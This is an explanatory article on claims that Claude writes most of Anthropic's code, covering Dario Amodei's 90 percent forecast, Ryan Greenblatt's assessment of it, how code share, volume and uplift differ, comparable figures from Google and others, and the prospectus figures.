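# Claims that Claude writes most of Anthropic's own code

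## What does it mean for Claude to write Anthropic's code?

Anthropic is an American company, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and software. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It is therefore legally required to balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

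Anthropic's engineers can write code with the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, which it released as a research preview in February 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. According to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product, Claude Code reads a body of code, edits files, runs commands and connects to a programmer's other tools. Most versions require a Claude subscription, and large firms buy it for whole departments. The payments company Stripe, for example, gave it to 1,370 engineers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page. So a claim about how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, most recently more than 90 percent, is also a claim about a product that Anthropic sells.

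### From a request to merged code

A software company keeps the source code of its products in a shared codebase, a large collection of text files that many engineers work on at once. An engineer normally changes a private copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared version. Someone reviews the proposal before the company accepts it. Programmers call this acceptance a merge, so merged code is code that the company has accepted into the shared codebase.

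Suppose a customer reports a broken export button. A few years ago an engineer would have found the file responsible, worked out the fault and corrected it. A little later she might have pasted the file into a chatbot and copied the answer back. With Claude Code she opens the program in the project's folder and types a sentence asking for a fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 post on how the company uses AI to develop AI, uses almost exactly this request as its example of a task for a new employee.

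The model then works in a loop. On its own it can only produce text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching files or running a command, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next action. Anthropic's documentation divides the work into gathering context, acting and verifying, though these phases overlap. For the export button, the model might search the project for the relevant code, read several files and run the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software does what it should. It uses the resulting error to edit the files, then runs the tests again. If they still fail, it tries something else.

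The agent can take dozens of actions without further input from the engineer, who can interrupt at any time to correct it. She also chooses how much it may do without her approval. In manual mode, she approves each edit and command. In auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a separate program called a classifier screens most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

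Once the tests pass, the engineer asks for a commit, which saves the change as a labeled step in the project's history, and opens a pull request. Claude Code adds a line to the commit crediting Claude unless she switches the feature off. A company needs some record like this for attribution, its method of deciding whether AI wrote a given line or change, because finished code doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it.

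Claude then reviews nearly every pull request at Anthropic, using a tool that the company also sells. In the version for customers, several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different type of bug, and a further step checks their findings against the code's actual behavior to filter out false positives. Anthropic says the average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The tool comments on the relevant lines but can't approve or block the change. Anthropic's launch post for the tool, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes approval as "still a human call". A person reads the change and either asks for corrections or accepts it, and once accepted, the code becomes part of the product.

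Engineers and researchers write plenty of code that is never merged, such as scripts they run once to plot a result or rename some files and then throw away. A percentage that includes such scripts measures something different from a percentage of merged code, and people who quote a figure in an interview often do not say which they mean.

### Where writing stops and directing begins

In the example, Claude produced every character of the repair. The engineer picked the problem, set the goal, could have stopped or redirected the work, and answered for the result. Anthropic uses "write" in this sense. The prospectus, as summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes engineers spending more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work and less writing code line by line. Saying that Claude wrote a change therefore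 tells readers where the text came from, but not who chose to make the change or how much human attention it took.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and Claude split decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude.

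These averages cover Claude Code users in general, of whom Anthropic's staff are a small part, and they rest on one model's analysis of another's transcripts. The sample also excludes sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it probably overstates the human role. Still, the pattern fits what the company reports about its own engineers.

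The boundary between directing code and writing it is blurred. An engineer who dictates the algorithm, the function names and the order of the steps has done much of what programmers mean by writing code, even if she never touches the file. An engineer who types "fix it" and glances at the result has done very little of it. In the session data, Claude took about eight actions per prompt where the person made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. Counting lines by author would attribute the code to Claude in both cases.

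Humans don't always do the reviewing, either. Claude comments on Claude's code, and a tired engineer may approve a long change after skimming it. Anthropic's customers tell the company that many of their pull requests get only a skim. Careful review can also take a lot of time. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

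### Share, volume and uplift

Public argument about these claims confuses three quantities. Share of code is the fraction of a stated body of code that a company attributes to AI. Code volume per engineer is how much code each engineer merges per day, usually given as a multiple of the amount in an earlier period. Uplift is how many times more useful work a person gets done in the same time with AI than without it. Most people care about uplift, but companies mostly publish share and volume, which a computer can count.

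Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 100 of her own plus 900 that Claude wrote. Claude's share of the code she merges is 90 percent, and her total volume is ten times higher than before.

Share and volume move together here, but they don't have to. If she wrote 10 lines herself and Claude supplied 90, the share would still be 90 percent, but the volume would not have changed. If she and Claude wrote 500 lines each, the volume would be ten times higher with a share of only 50 percent. In general, if she used to merge L lines a day and now merges h written by hand and c from Claude, Claude's share is c/(h + c) and the volume is (h + c)/L times what it was. Neither formula includes the value of the lines or how long she worked, so neither can be used to calculate the uplift.

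Several quite different stories fit her 1,000 lines:

- Claude's 900 lines are features she would otherwise have spent nine more days coding, they are as good as hers, and supervising them costs her no extra time. On the coding part of her job she is ten times as productive.
- Claude needs 300 lines for what she would have done in 100. The 900 lines are then worth 300 of hers, and the gain on coding is four times.
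- Some 800 of the lines make up a viewer for test results that she would never have built by hand and opens twice. The gain is a little over two times.
- The new code contains faults that take her longer to repair than the code saved her. The uplift is below one, and she would have done better without the tool.

How much time Claude saves an engineer also depends on how much of her work is coding. Suppose a project used to take her two days of coding and two days of other things, such as agreeing on a design and waiting for colleagues. If Claude cuts the coding time to zero and the rest stays the same, the project still takes two days, and no further improvement in coding can shorten it. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

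*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also raises the difficulty that there is no known way to convert the share of code AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. The post guesses that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very low value. A reader replied that anything under four times would be surprising if the 90 percent referred to committed code, since good organizations hold developers responsible for the quality of their pull requests. The disagreement depends on whether review keeps low-value code out of the codebase. It probably does so only in part, because reviewers will catch code that does not work but may approve working code that nobody needs.

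Estimating uplift from code volume requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has to assume how much of their time Anthropic's researchers spent coding before AI, how far extra code can substitute for their other work, and whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. Others at METR disagree with the modeling.

### Who makes the claims, and on what evidence

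The claims come from a few sources at Anthropic. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and he has since quoted figures for Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, is another prominent source. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in January, he said his team now hires mostly generalists because "the model can fill in the details". Anthropic's research posts give percentages and multiples with some account of the method, and its October 2026 share filing repeats such figures for investors. Anthropic and its staff have something to gain from a high number, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) relays a trade publication's remark that the figure in the filing also serves as advertising.

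The claims rest on four kinds of evidence, some more useful than others. Executives' statements show what Anthropic's leaders believed, or wanted others to believe, on a given date, and they can be used to check predictions. They are poor measurements because the speaker seldom says which code is being counted. The Redwood Research post gave little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks and much more to the specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models.

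Company logs automatically record who merged what, so they can establish the share and volume of code attributed to Claude if the company defines its terms. Infobae points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that it does not state how much of Claude's code reaches the product without human edits. The logs also cannot show what the same engineers would have done without Claude.

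Self-reports, in which people estimate how much they use AI or how much it helps them, do address uplift and are easy to collect. But people's perceptions can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Kwa recalls a METR experiment from early 2025 in which programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

That experiment was a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people get the AI tool. Because the groups don't otherwise differ systematically, researchers can estimate how much the tool changed working time, usually with a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. The estimate applies to the people, tasks and tools in the trial, so a result for volunteer programmers using the models of early 2025 may not hold for Anthropic's engineers, who work on other code with much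 stronger models and have had far more practice.

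## Did Amodei's 90 percent prediction come true?

Amodei made the prediction on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Mike Froman, the council's president, had asked him about AI and jobs, and Amodei used programming as an example because AI was making the most progress there. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that "in three to six months" the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

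Amodei was more confident about the 90 percent than about "essentially all". He said "I think we'll be there" about the 90 percent, with a deadline between June and September 2025. He said only "may" about "essentially all", and people who quote him often leave that word out.

He immediately added that programmers would still specify what the software is for, decide on the overall design, fit new code to code others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such work was left to them, but he thought AI would later take over those "little islands" as well. So he was not forecasting that 90 percent of programmers would be out of work by the autumn. Still, he was answering a question about jobs, and in the same answer he said he expected AI eventually to do everything humans can, so some listeners understandably heard a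 forecast of layoffs.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. His wording, "the world" where AI writes 90 percent of "the code", seems to cover all programmers. He has since defended the claim mainly by pointing to Anthropic, where whether the prediction came true depends partly on whether one-off scripts count.

### How Amodei restated it

In September 2025, as the six-month deadline passed, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", a remark Ryan Greenblatt quotes in the Redwood Research post on the prediction. Amodei added that people thought his forecast was wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. Only the top of his range matches the forecast, since at 70 percent people would write three times as much of the code as at 90 percent.

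A month later, Amodei went further in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. He acknowledged that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Several articles reported 90 percent as a company-wide figure.

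He returned to the subject in early 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. "That happened, at least at some places", he said of the prediction, and he named Anthropic and many users of its models. He did not mention that it had happened late. He also played down its importance, calling it "a very weak criterion" that people had confused with a claim about jobs, and he set out a series of milestones, each harder than the one before:

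1. The model writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. The model writes all of the lines.
3. The model does 90 percent of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. The model does all of the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei expects the last of these to happen too, though he thinks engineers will first move to higher-level work such as managing. He said that going from 90 to 100 percent of lines makes a big difference to productivity, which follows from Amdahl's law. Suppose every line takes the same time to write and Claude's lines take none. If people still write a tenth of the code, coding can go at most ten times faster, and if they write a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. The last tenth is probably the hardest to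 write, which would make the actual limit lower. One reader of Greenblatt's post reported that an Anthropic employee thought most of the work happens in the remaining 10 percent.

Patel objected that line counts are a poor measure of productivity, since compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in a sense. Amodei agreed, and guessed that coding models were giving a total speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. By his account, then, a company can pass the 90 percent mark and still see a fairly modest speed-up.

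### What Greenblatt found

Greenblatt published his assessment in October 2025, a little over seven months after the prediction. He read it as a claim about Anthropic alone, which he considered charitable to Amodei because the prediction would have looked substantially worse if applied to all professional software engineering. He had no access to company logs, so his numbers are estimates based on Amodei's public remarks, other statements by staff and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

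Greenblatt thought AI was writing, on average, about half of the lines Anthropic merged. A minority of teams had reached roughly 90 percent. For all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts, the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. He warned that this broader share is hard to measure and could change a lot with small changes in what one includes. An Anthropic employee had claimed 90 percent for the whole company at The Curve, an AI conference, but Greenblatt came to believe this was false.

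Greenblatt also defined what would count as fulfilling the prediction, which Amodei had not done. The code had to come from the sort of work that Anthropic's human employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, and he would probably measure it by what enters the company's shared repositories. This excludes code that models write during reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Models write so much code this way that counting it could bring AI's share close to 100 percent without helping any engineers. Greenblatt also excluded text that AI generates as training material, and probably one-off code that nobody merges.

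He was generous in counting code that no one would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was of a kind that employees sometimes write, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment. Anthropic could therefore have reached 90 percent by producing many more such pages, even if its engineers wrote as much code by hand as before, but he estimated that it still fell well short.

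Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which would put the chance of success by month six at around 65 percent. He now expected it to take more like nine to fifteen months, or until between December 2025 and June 2026. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" against Amodei had he given a full forecast of his own. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the rival's probability. If Amodei's words implied a 35 percent chance of missing the six-month mark, someone who put it at 70 percent would have gained exactly one bit. That is a fairly small penalty, consistent with a forecast that correctly predicted the direction of change but expected it too soon.

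Greenblatt was more concerned by what Amodei said after the deadline passed. Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true", and when Benioff pressed him, he narrowed the claim without clearly retracting it. Amodei had reason to want the prediction to look right and AI progress to look fast. Greenblatt argued that this matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because part of its plan for reducing catastrophic risks from AI depends on other people believing what it reports about capabilities and dangers. He saw a pattern in which misconceptions that suit Anthropic's leaders go uncorrected, and thought the strongest were among its own employees and about safety. Anthropic had also forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and he feared the company would be slow to admit it if that forecast also failed.

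In Amodei's defense, he qualified the claim within seconds, and "many teams" could mean a minority of teams. Greenblatt acknowledged that anyone who listened to the whole exchange could get a nearly correct picture, and that people often misreport what Amodei says. He also praised Amodei for making checkable predictions at all and worried that his own post might discourage others from doing so. But the interview with Patel supports Greenblatt's criticism. Several months after the post, Amodei again told a large audience that the prediction had come true at Anthropic, and again left out the missed deadline. A listener would reasonably conclude that it had come true on time.

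### Replies to the assessment

Some people thought that anyone scoring the prediction by lines of code had misunderstood it. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one participant marked it false and added that lines were not a relevant measure, since anyone can write a script that generates thousands of them. Another replied that lines are a bad measure of productivity or of jobs replaced, but a fairly natural measure of the amount of code, which is what Amodei had talked about. The first participant then proposed counting code merged at big technology companies, and expected that share to have been below 90 percent too. Their views were close by the end. Amodei described his forecast to Patel as one about "90% of the lines of code", which supports scoring it by lines, though he had not mentioned lines in the original.

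The same defender of counting lines of code doubted that judging the prediction by Anthropic was charitable. AI should write the largest share of code at companies whose routine work involves many small variations on established patterns, and a smaller share at a company building something new. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff have the easiest access to Claude and extra reasons to use it. One reason, which Greenblatt mentions, is that people may use AI as much as they can to learn how and to test the company's own product. Judging by the figures other companies have published, access and incentives have had the stronger effect.

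Other readers thought Greenblatt's 50 percent was too high. A developer with more than twenty years' experience wrote that AI tools had consistently given him poor results. He described code, which he believed an AI had written, where three quarters of the endpoints (the addresses through which other programs call a service) had no use. Someone else found 50 percent plausible because AI adds tests, comments and defensive error handling, which usually have some value, if not much. For a small change, these additions can run to five times as many lines as the change itself. If an engineer writes a 100-line change by hand and Claude adds 500 such lines, Claude's share is 83 percent, although the engineer wrote everything that alters what the program does.

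A company average can also hide which code people write. One reader imagined nine simple web applications written entirely by AI and one codebase of the company's most valuable algorithms written mostly by hand. If the ten are of similar size, AI's share is about 90 percent.

### Shares at other companies

Google has given the longest series of figures. In October 2024 AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code, as McKenna (2024) reported in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*. The share reached 50 percent in the autumn of 2025. By April 22, 2026 it was 75 percent, according to *Cloud Next '26*, a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), who described the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". He wrote that Google was only now shifting to fully agentic workflows, so the 75 percent presumably includes a good deal of code from simpler tools.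 Seven months after Amodei's deadline, Google was still 15 points short of the 90 percent he predicted.

Microsoft's figure is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on April 29, 2025 that AI had written "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", as Crouse (2025) reported in *20% to 30% of Our Code Was Written by AI*. A repo, or repository, holds old code as well as new, while Google's percentages refer to new code only. If a company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 5 million in a year, and AI writes 90 percent of the new lines, AI has written only 4.5 million of the repository's 105 million lines, a little over 4 percent. Nadella probably meant new code, since 30 percent of all Microsoft's code would be a surprisingly large amount for AI to have written by early 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing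 is costly* still gave "up to 30%" in 2026, so the figure may well be out of date.

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reported in spring 2026 that AI generated 65 percent of its new code. Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

No one has measured the share of code that AI writes across the software industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, an article from October 2026, collects the closest available estimates. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 programmers and managers of programmers. The 979 who answered the relevant question estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure is probably too high for the industry, because everyone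 surveyed had used AI at work in the past year and because it includes code that AI helped with but did not write. The same people expected 55 percent for 2026 and 65 percent for 2027.

In June 2026, New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software, released a commissioned survey of 200 American technology managers at larger companies that already used AI for programming. Two thirds of them put AI's share of their weekly code output between 51 and 75 percent. These figures are managers' guesses, and they again count "significantly refactored" code along with generated code, but most are still well below 90 percent.

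Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports a later interview in which Pichai said that the percentage no longer means much, now that AI influences nearly every line Google ships. Google looks instead at productivity, the size of the projects its engineers can take on, and code quality. This is a sensible view, but the most complete public series outside Anthropic may therefore end at 75 percent.

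### The score at three dates

The table shows how accurate the 90 percent forecast was at its deadline in September 2025 and six and twelve months later. The September 2025 entries for Anthropic are Greenblatt's estimates, and the September 2026 entry for its merged code comes from the company's prospectus.

| Whose code | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | No. Google was at 50 percent that autumn | Almost certainly not. Google was at 75 percent in April | Probably not. No industry-wide data |
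| Anthropic's merged code | No. About 50 percent | No data, only claims by Amodei and his staff | Yes, on the company's own figure of more than 90 percent |
| All Anthropic code, including one-off scripts | Possibly. Nearer 90 percent than 50 | No data | No data, but probably yes |

The most frustrating gap in the figures for merged code is March 2026, which falls within the period when Greenblatt expected the share to reach 90 percent. The nearest evidence is a remark Boris Cherny made in January, reported by Fortune, that "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic was AI-generated. He had not edited code by hand for more than two months, and he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the next, all of which he said Claude had written in full. His account of his own work is specific enough to believe, but his figure for everyone else is an impression, and he is judging his own product.

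That impression looks too high given the prospectus, which puts the figure at more than 90 percent for September 2026, eight months after Cherny spoke. "More than 90" could mean 99, but Anthropic would have had good reason to publish a number that high. If the prospectus measures something close to merged code, Anthropic passed Amodei's mark between October 2025 and September 2026, so his forecast was between a month and about a year late.

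The September 2026 entry for one-off scripts is an inference. Greenblatt thought that including these scripts raised AI's share in 2025, and there is no obvious reason for that effect to have reversed.

The other half of the prediction, that AI may write "essentially all" code by March 2026, is almost impossible to score because Amodei said only that it "may" happen and gave no probability. It plainly had not happened at most companies by then. At Anthropic it was true of some engineers, including Cherny, but probably not yet of the company as a whole.

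### The forecasts that followed

By then Amodei had made a more ambitious prediction. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model produced. He then guessed that "we might be six to 12 months away", or between July 2026 and January 2027, from a model that does most, "maybe all", of what software engineers do from end to end.

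A few weeks later, he gave Patel a forecast of "one or two years" for end-to-end coding, which would mean early 2027 to early 2028. The two forecasts are consistent if the Davos one was the earliest date he thought likely and the other was the one he felt sure of. He also told Patel he saw no way it could take ten years, apart from disasters such as a war over Taiwan. Anyone checking his forecasts later will have to choose between dates up to a year apart, much as they had to choose between definitions of "the code" in 2025.

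The new target is clearer in one respect, because Amodei told Patel which tasks he counts as an engineer's, including memos, whereas in March 2025 he had left "the code" undefined. By that list, Anthropic had not reached "all" by October 2026, because its prospectus still describes engineers directing Claude and reviewing its work. Whether it had reached "most" depends on what share of an engineer's job one assigns to directing and reviewing.

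## What share of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

Anthropic's latest figure, for September 2026, is more than 90 percent. Four months earlier it was more than 80 percent, and before Claude Code came out in February 2025 it was in the low single digits. In between, Anthropic's executives and engineers gave other figures, from 70 to 100 percent. Some of these seem to contradict one another, mostly because the speakers were talking about different code.

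### The figures in order

The highest early figures describe small parts of the company. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports an internal estimate that Claude had generated roughly 90 percent of Claude Code's own code. That share is probably higher than in Anthropic's other codebases, because Claude Code is young, so little of its code predates coding agents, and its developers know the tool best. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, said that Claude had written every line he shipped in December 2025, but he is one engineer and not a typical one.

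Figures for the whole company were less clear. Amodei said "70, 80, 90%" in September 2025, and Anthropic gave Fortune almost the same range, 70 to 90 percent, in January 2026. Cherny's impression that month was "pretty much 100%". The official range is easier to believe, but it is 20 points wide, which could reflect differences between teams, different ways of counting, or uncertainty.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, put the share at "90%-plus" on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. Thubron reported the remark in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, a month after Google announced its 75 percent figure, which places the article in May. Anthropic's own count for May was lower. In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, the company said Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged that month.

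Anthropic gave the last figure in its share prospectus of October 26, 2026, reporting that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Business Standard reported that the company repeated the figure in an amended filing.

| Period | Who gave the figure | Which code | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back in June 2026 | Merged code | Low single digits |
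| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | "The code written at Anthropic" | 70 to 90 percent |
| Around the end of 2025 | Anthropic, internal estimate | Claude Code's own codebase | About 90 percent |
| December 2025 | Boris Cherny | Code he shipped himself | 100 percent |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, to Fortune | The whole company, not defined further | 70 to 90 percent |
| Spring 2026 | Krishna Rao | The company's code, not defined further | More than 90 percent |
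| May 2026 | Anthropic | Lines merged to production | More than 80 percent |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, in its prospectus | "Contributions" to the codebase | More than 90 percent |

Journalists have understandably mixed these up, since *When AI builds itself* contains both an 80 and a 90, the second in a footnote. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the larger number, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the smaller. Someone who read only the first headline would think that nothing changed between May and September, while someone who read only the second would see a jump of ten points. A widely shared post wrongly claimed that 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected this, explaining that the figure describes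 code, not people.

### How Anthropic counts merged code

The footnote explains the May figure. Anthropic takes the lines it merged to production, meaning the live version of its software, and works out what fraction of them it can attribute to Claude. As a formula:

share = (lines attributed to Claude) / (all lines merged to production)

Anthropic calls this conservative for two reasons, one to do with the top of the fraction and one with the bottom.

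The numerator, the count of lines written by Claude, is too low because the attribution pipeline, which decides which lines came from Claude, misses some of them. Anthropic does not describe these gaps. They likely include commits by engineers who have turned off the line crediting Claude, and code copied from a chat window. If the pipeline recognizes only a fraction r of Claude's lines, the true share is the measured share divided by r. For example, if the measured share is 80 percent and the pipeline recognizes 95 percent of Claude's lines, the true share is about 84 percent.

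The denominator in Anthropic's formula is too large for comparing Claude with people, because it includes code that neither wrote. Ordinary programs with no AI in them generate a good deal of the code in a codebase. For example, projects often have a file that lists the exact version of every outside package they use. When an engineer adds one package, a tool can rewrite hundreds of lines in that file. Tools also generate code from descriptions of data formats. Anthropic's formula counts these lines in the total, so they lower Claude's share just as hand-written lines would.

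The gaps in attribution also affect the starting figure. According to Anthropic, staff in the chatbot years had the model produce short snippets and copied them into their editors. Pasted snippets look the same as code typed by hand, so the "low single digits" of early 2025 probably leave out some AI-written code and make the later rise look steeper than it was. The effect can't be very large. To cut the rise in half, chatbots would have had to write around 40 percent of Anthropic's merged code before Claude Code existed, and Greenblatt put the share at only about half as late as October 2025.

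Both of Anthropic's corrections raise Claude's share. Anthropic lists none in the footnote that would lower it, although some probably exist. If the pipeline relies on the credit line in a commit, it may count the whole commit as Claude's even when an engineer typed part of it. It is also unclear from the footnote who gets credit for a line that Claude drafted and a person then corrected. Amodei, as quoted by Tech Newsday, describes the human tenth of the work as partly "editing the code". Engineers like Cherny, who make no edits by hand, don't create this problem, but others presumably do. "Conservative" is probably still a fair description, because there are fewer lines of mixed authorship when staff delegate more. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of any of these errors.

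### One week, four percentages

The 90 percent figure given by Anthropic's leaders includes scripts and experimental code, according to the same footnote. Claude probably writes nearly all of that code. Nobody has to maintain a script that plots one graph, so an engineer has little reason to write it herself or look at it closely. Scripts are also hard to count because they are never merged, and merging is what leaves a record. Anthropic therefore presents the 90 percent as an estimate and the 80 percent as a measurement.

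Suppose that in one week a company merges 1,000 lines that people wrote by hand, 4,000 that Claude wrote and 1,000 that other tools generated automatically. Claude also writes 5,000 lines of scripts that nobody merges. The company could truthfully publish any of these shares:

| What the company counts | Claude's lines | All lines | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything merged | 4,000 | 6,000 | 67 percent |
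| Merged code without auto-generated lines | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80 percent |
| Merged code without auto-generated lines, plus scripts | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90 percent |
| Everything, merged or not | 9,000 | 11,000 | 82 percent |

People typed 1,000 lines in every row. If the attribution pipeline also missed a tenth of Claude's merged lines, Claude's share in the first row would fall to 60 percent, 30 percentage points below the third row.

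The formula in the footnote corresponds to the first row. By that count, Claude's real share at Anthropic was above 80 percent, so Claude must have written a larger proportion of the code than in the imaginary week. With 1,000 hand-written and 1,000 auto-generated lines, Claude would have to write 8,000 lines to reach 80 percent of everything merged. Leaving out the auto-generated lines would then raise its share to 89 percent, and also counting 5,000 lines of scripts would raise it to 93 percent.

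The leaders' 90 percent and the measured 80 percent are therefore compatible, and it takes fairly little to explain the difference. Dropping auto-generated lines would raise the measured share to 90 percent if they made up a ninth of everything merged. The share would also be 90 percent if the pipeline missed one in nine of Claude's lines, or if Claude wrote as many lines of scripts as the company merged in total and those were counted. All three could be partly true at once. Rao and Amodei may well have been right about Anthropic's code in the broad sense, while most of their listeners thought they meant the code in its products.

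Another weakness of the broad count, which includes scripts, is that it can approach 100 percent without anyone delegating any more of the product. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. That many agents can produce enormous amounts of experimental code. If Claude's scripts in the imaginary week grew from 5,000 lines to 50,000, its share in the third row would rise from 90 to 98 percent, though people would still be typing 1,000 lines and the merged code would be the same.

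### What is a contribution?

In May, Anthropic counted lines merged to production. The prospectus figure looks like an update, but it counts "contributions" to the codebase, a term that Infobae found the prospectus does not define.

The choice of measure matters most when people and Claude work on the same change. Suppose there are 100 pull requests of 100 lines each. Claude wrote 60 of them alone, a person wrote 10 alone, and in the other 30 each wrote half the lines. Claude contributed to 90 percent of the pull requests, wrote 75 percent of the lines, and wrote 60 percent of the pull requests alone. A company could accurately report the 90 percent figure as the share of contributions involving Claude.

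Other companies publish looser figures. Chime, a financial technology firm, reported that the AI-assisted share of its shipped code rose from 29 to 84 percent in four months, according to Thubron's list of such announcements. Some companies on the list count new code, some count shipped code and some count AI-assisted work, so Thubron warns that the numbers are not always directly comparable. Anthropic's wording is stricter than Chime's because it reports contributions that Claude *wrote*.

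Two details suggest that the prospectus means lines of code. It measures output by the average daily volume of code each engineer contributes to the codebase, which had grown more than 45-fold since 2024, so "contribute" there refers to something measured by volume. And a contribution "to the codebase" would normally be merged code, which excludes throwaway scripts. If the prospectus does mean lines, the September figure continues the series from May, and the share of code that Claude did not write fell from just under 20 percent to just under 10 percent in four months.

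However, a new counting rule could produce much of the same rise. In the imaginary week with 8,000 Claude lines, leaving out auto-generated code moved the share from 80 to 89 percent. Anthropic may also have fixed gaps in its attribution pipeline over the summer, which would raise the figure without any change in how engineers work. Still, a real increase is likely. If Greenblatt's estimate for October 2025 was about right, the share grew by some 30 points in the seven months to May, more than four points a month. Another ten points by September would be slower growth than that.

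### Who has checked the figures?

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it calculates several of its operating metrics from internal systems and that no third party has independently verified them. The 90 percent figure comes from those internal records, according to Infobae.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that reviews prospectuses, does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff may, however, ask a company to substantiate its business claims during the confidential stage of a review, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. They had Anthropic's draft for nearly five months, from June 1, before the public saw it. It is not yet public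 whether they asked about the share of code Claude writes. The SEC normally releases its letters to a company at least 20 business days after a review ends, and Anthropic's registration took effect only on November 18, the day Anthropic (2026) set the price of its shares.

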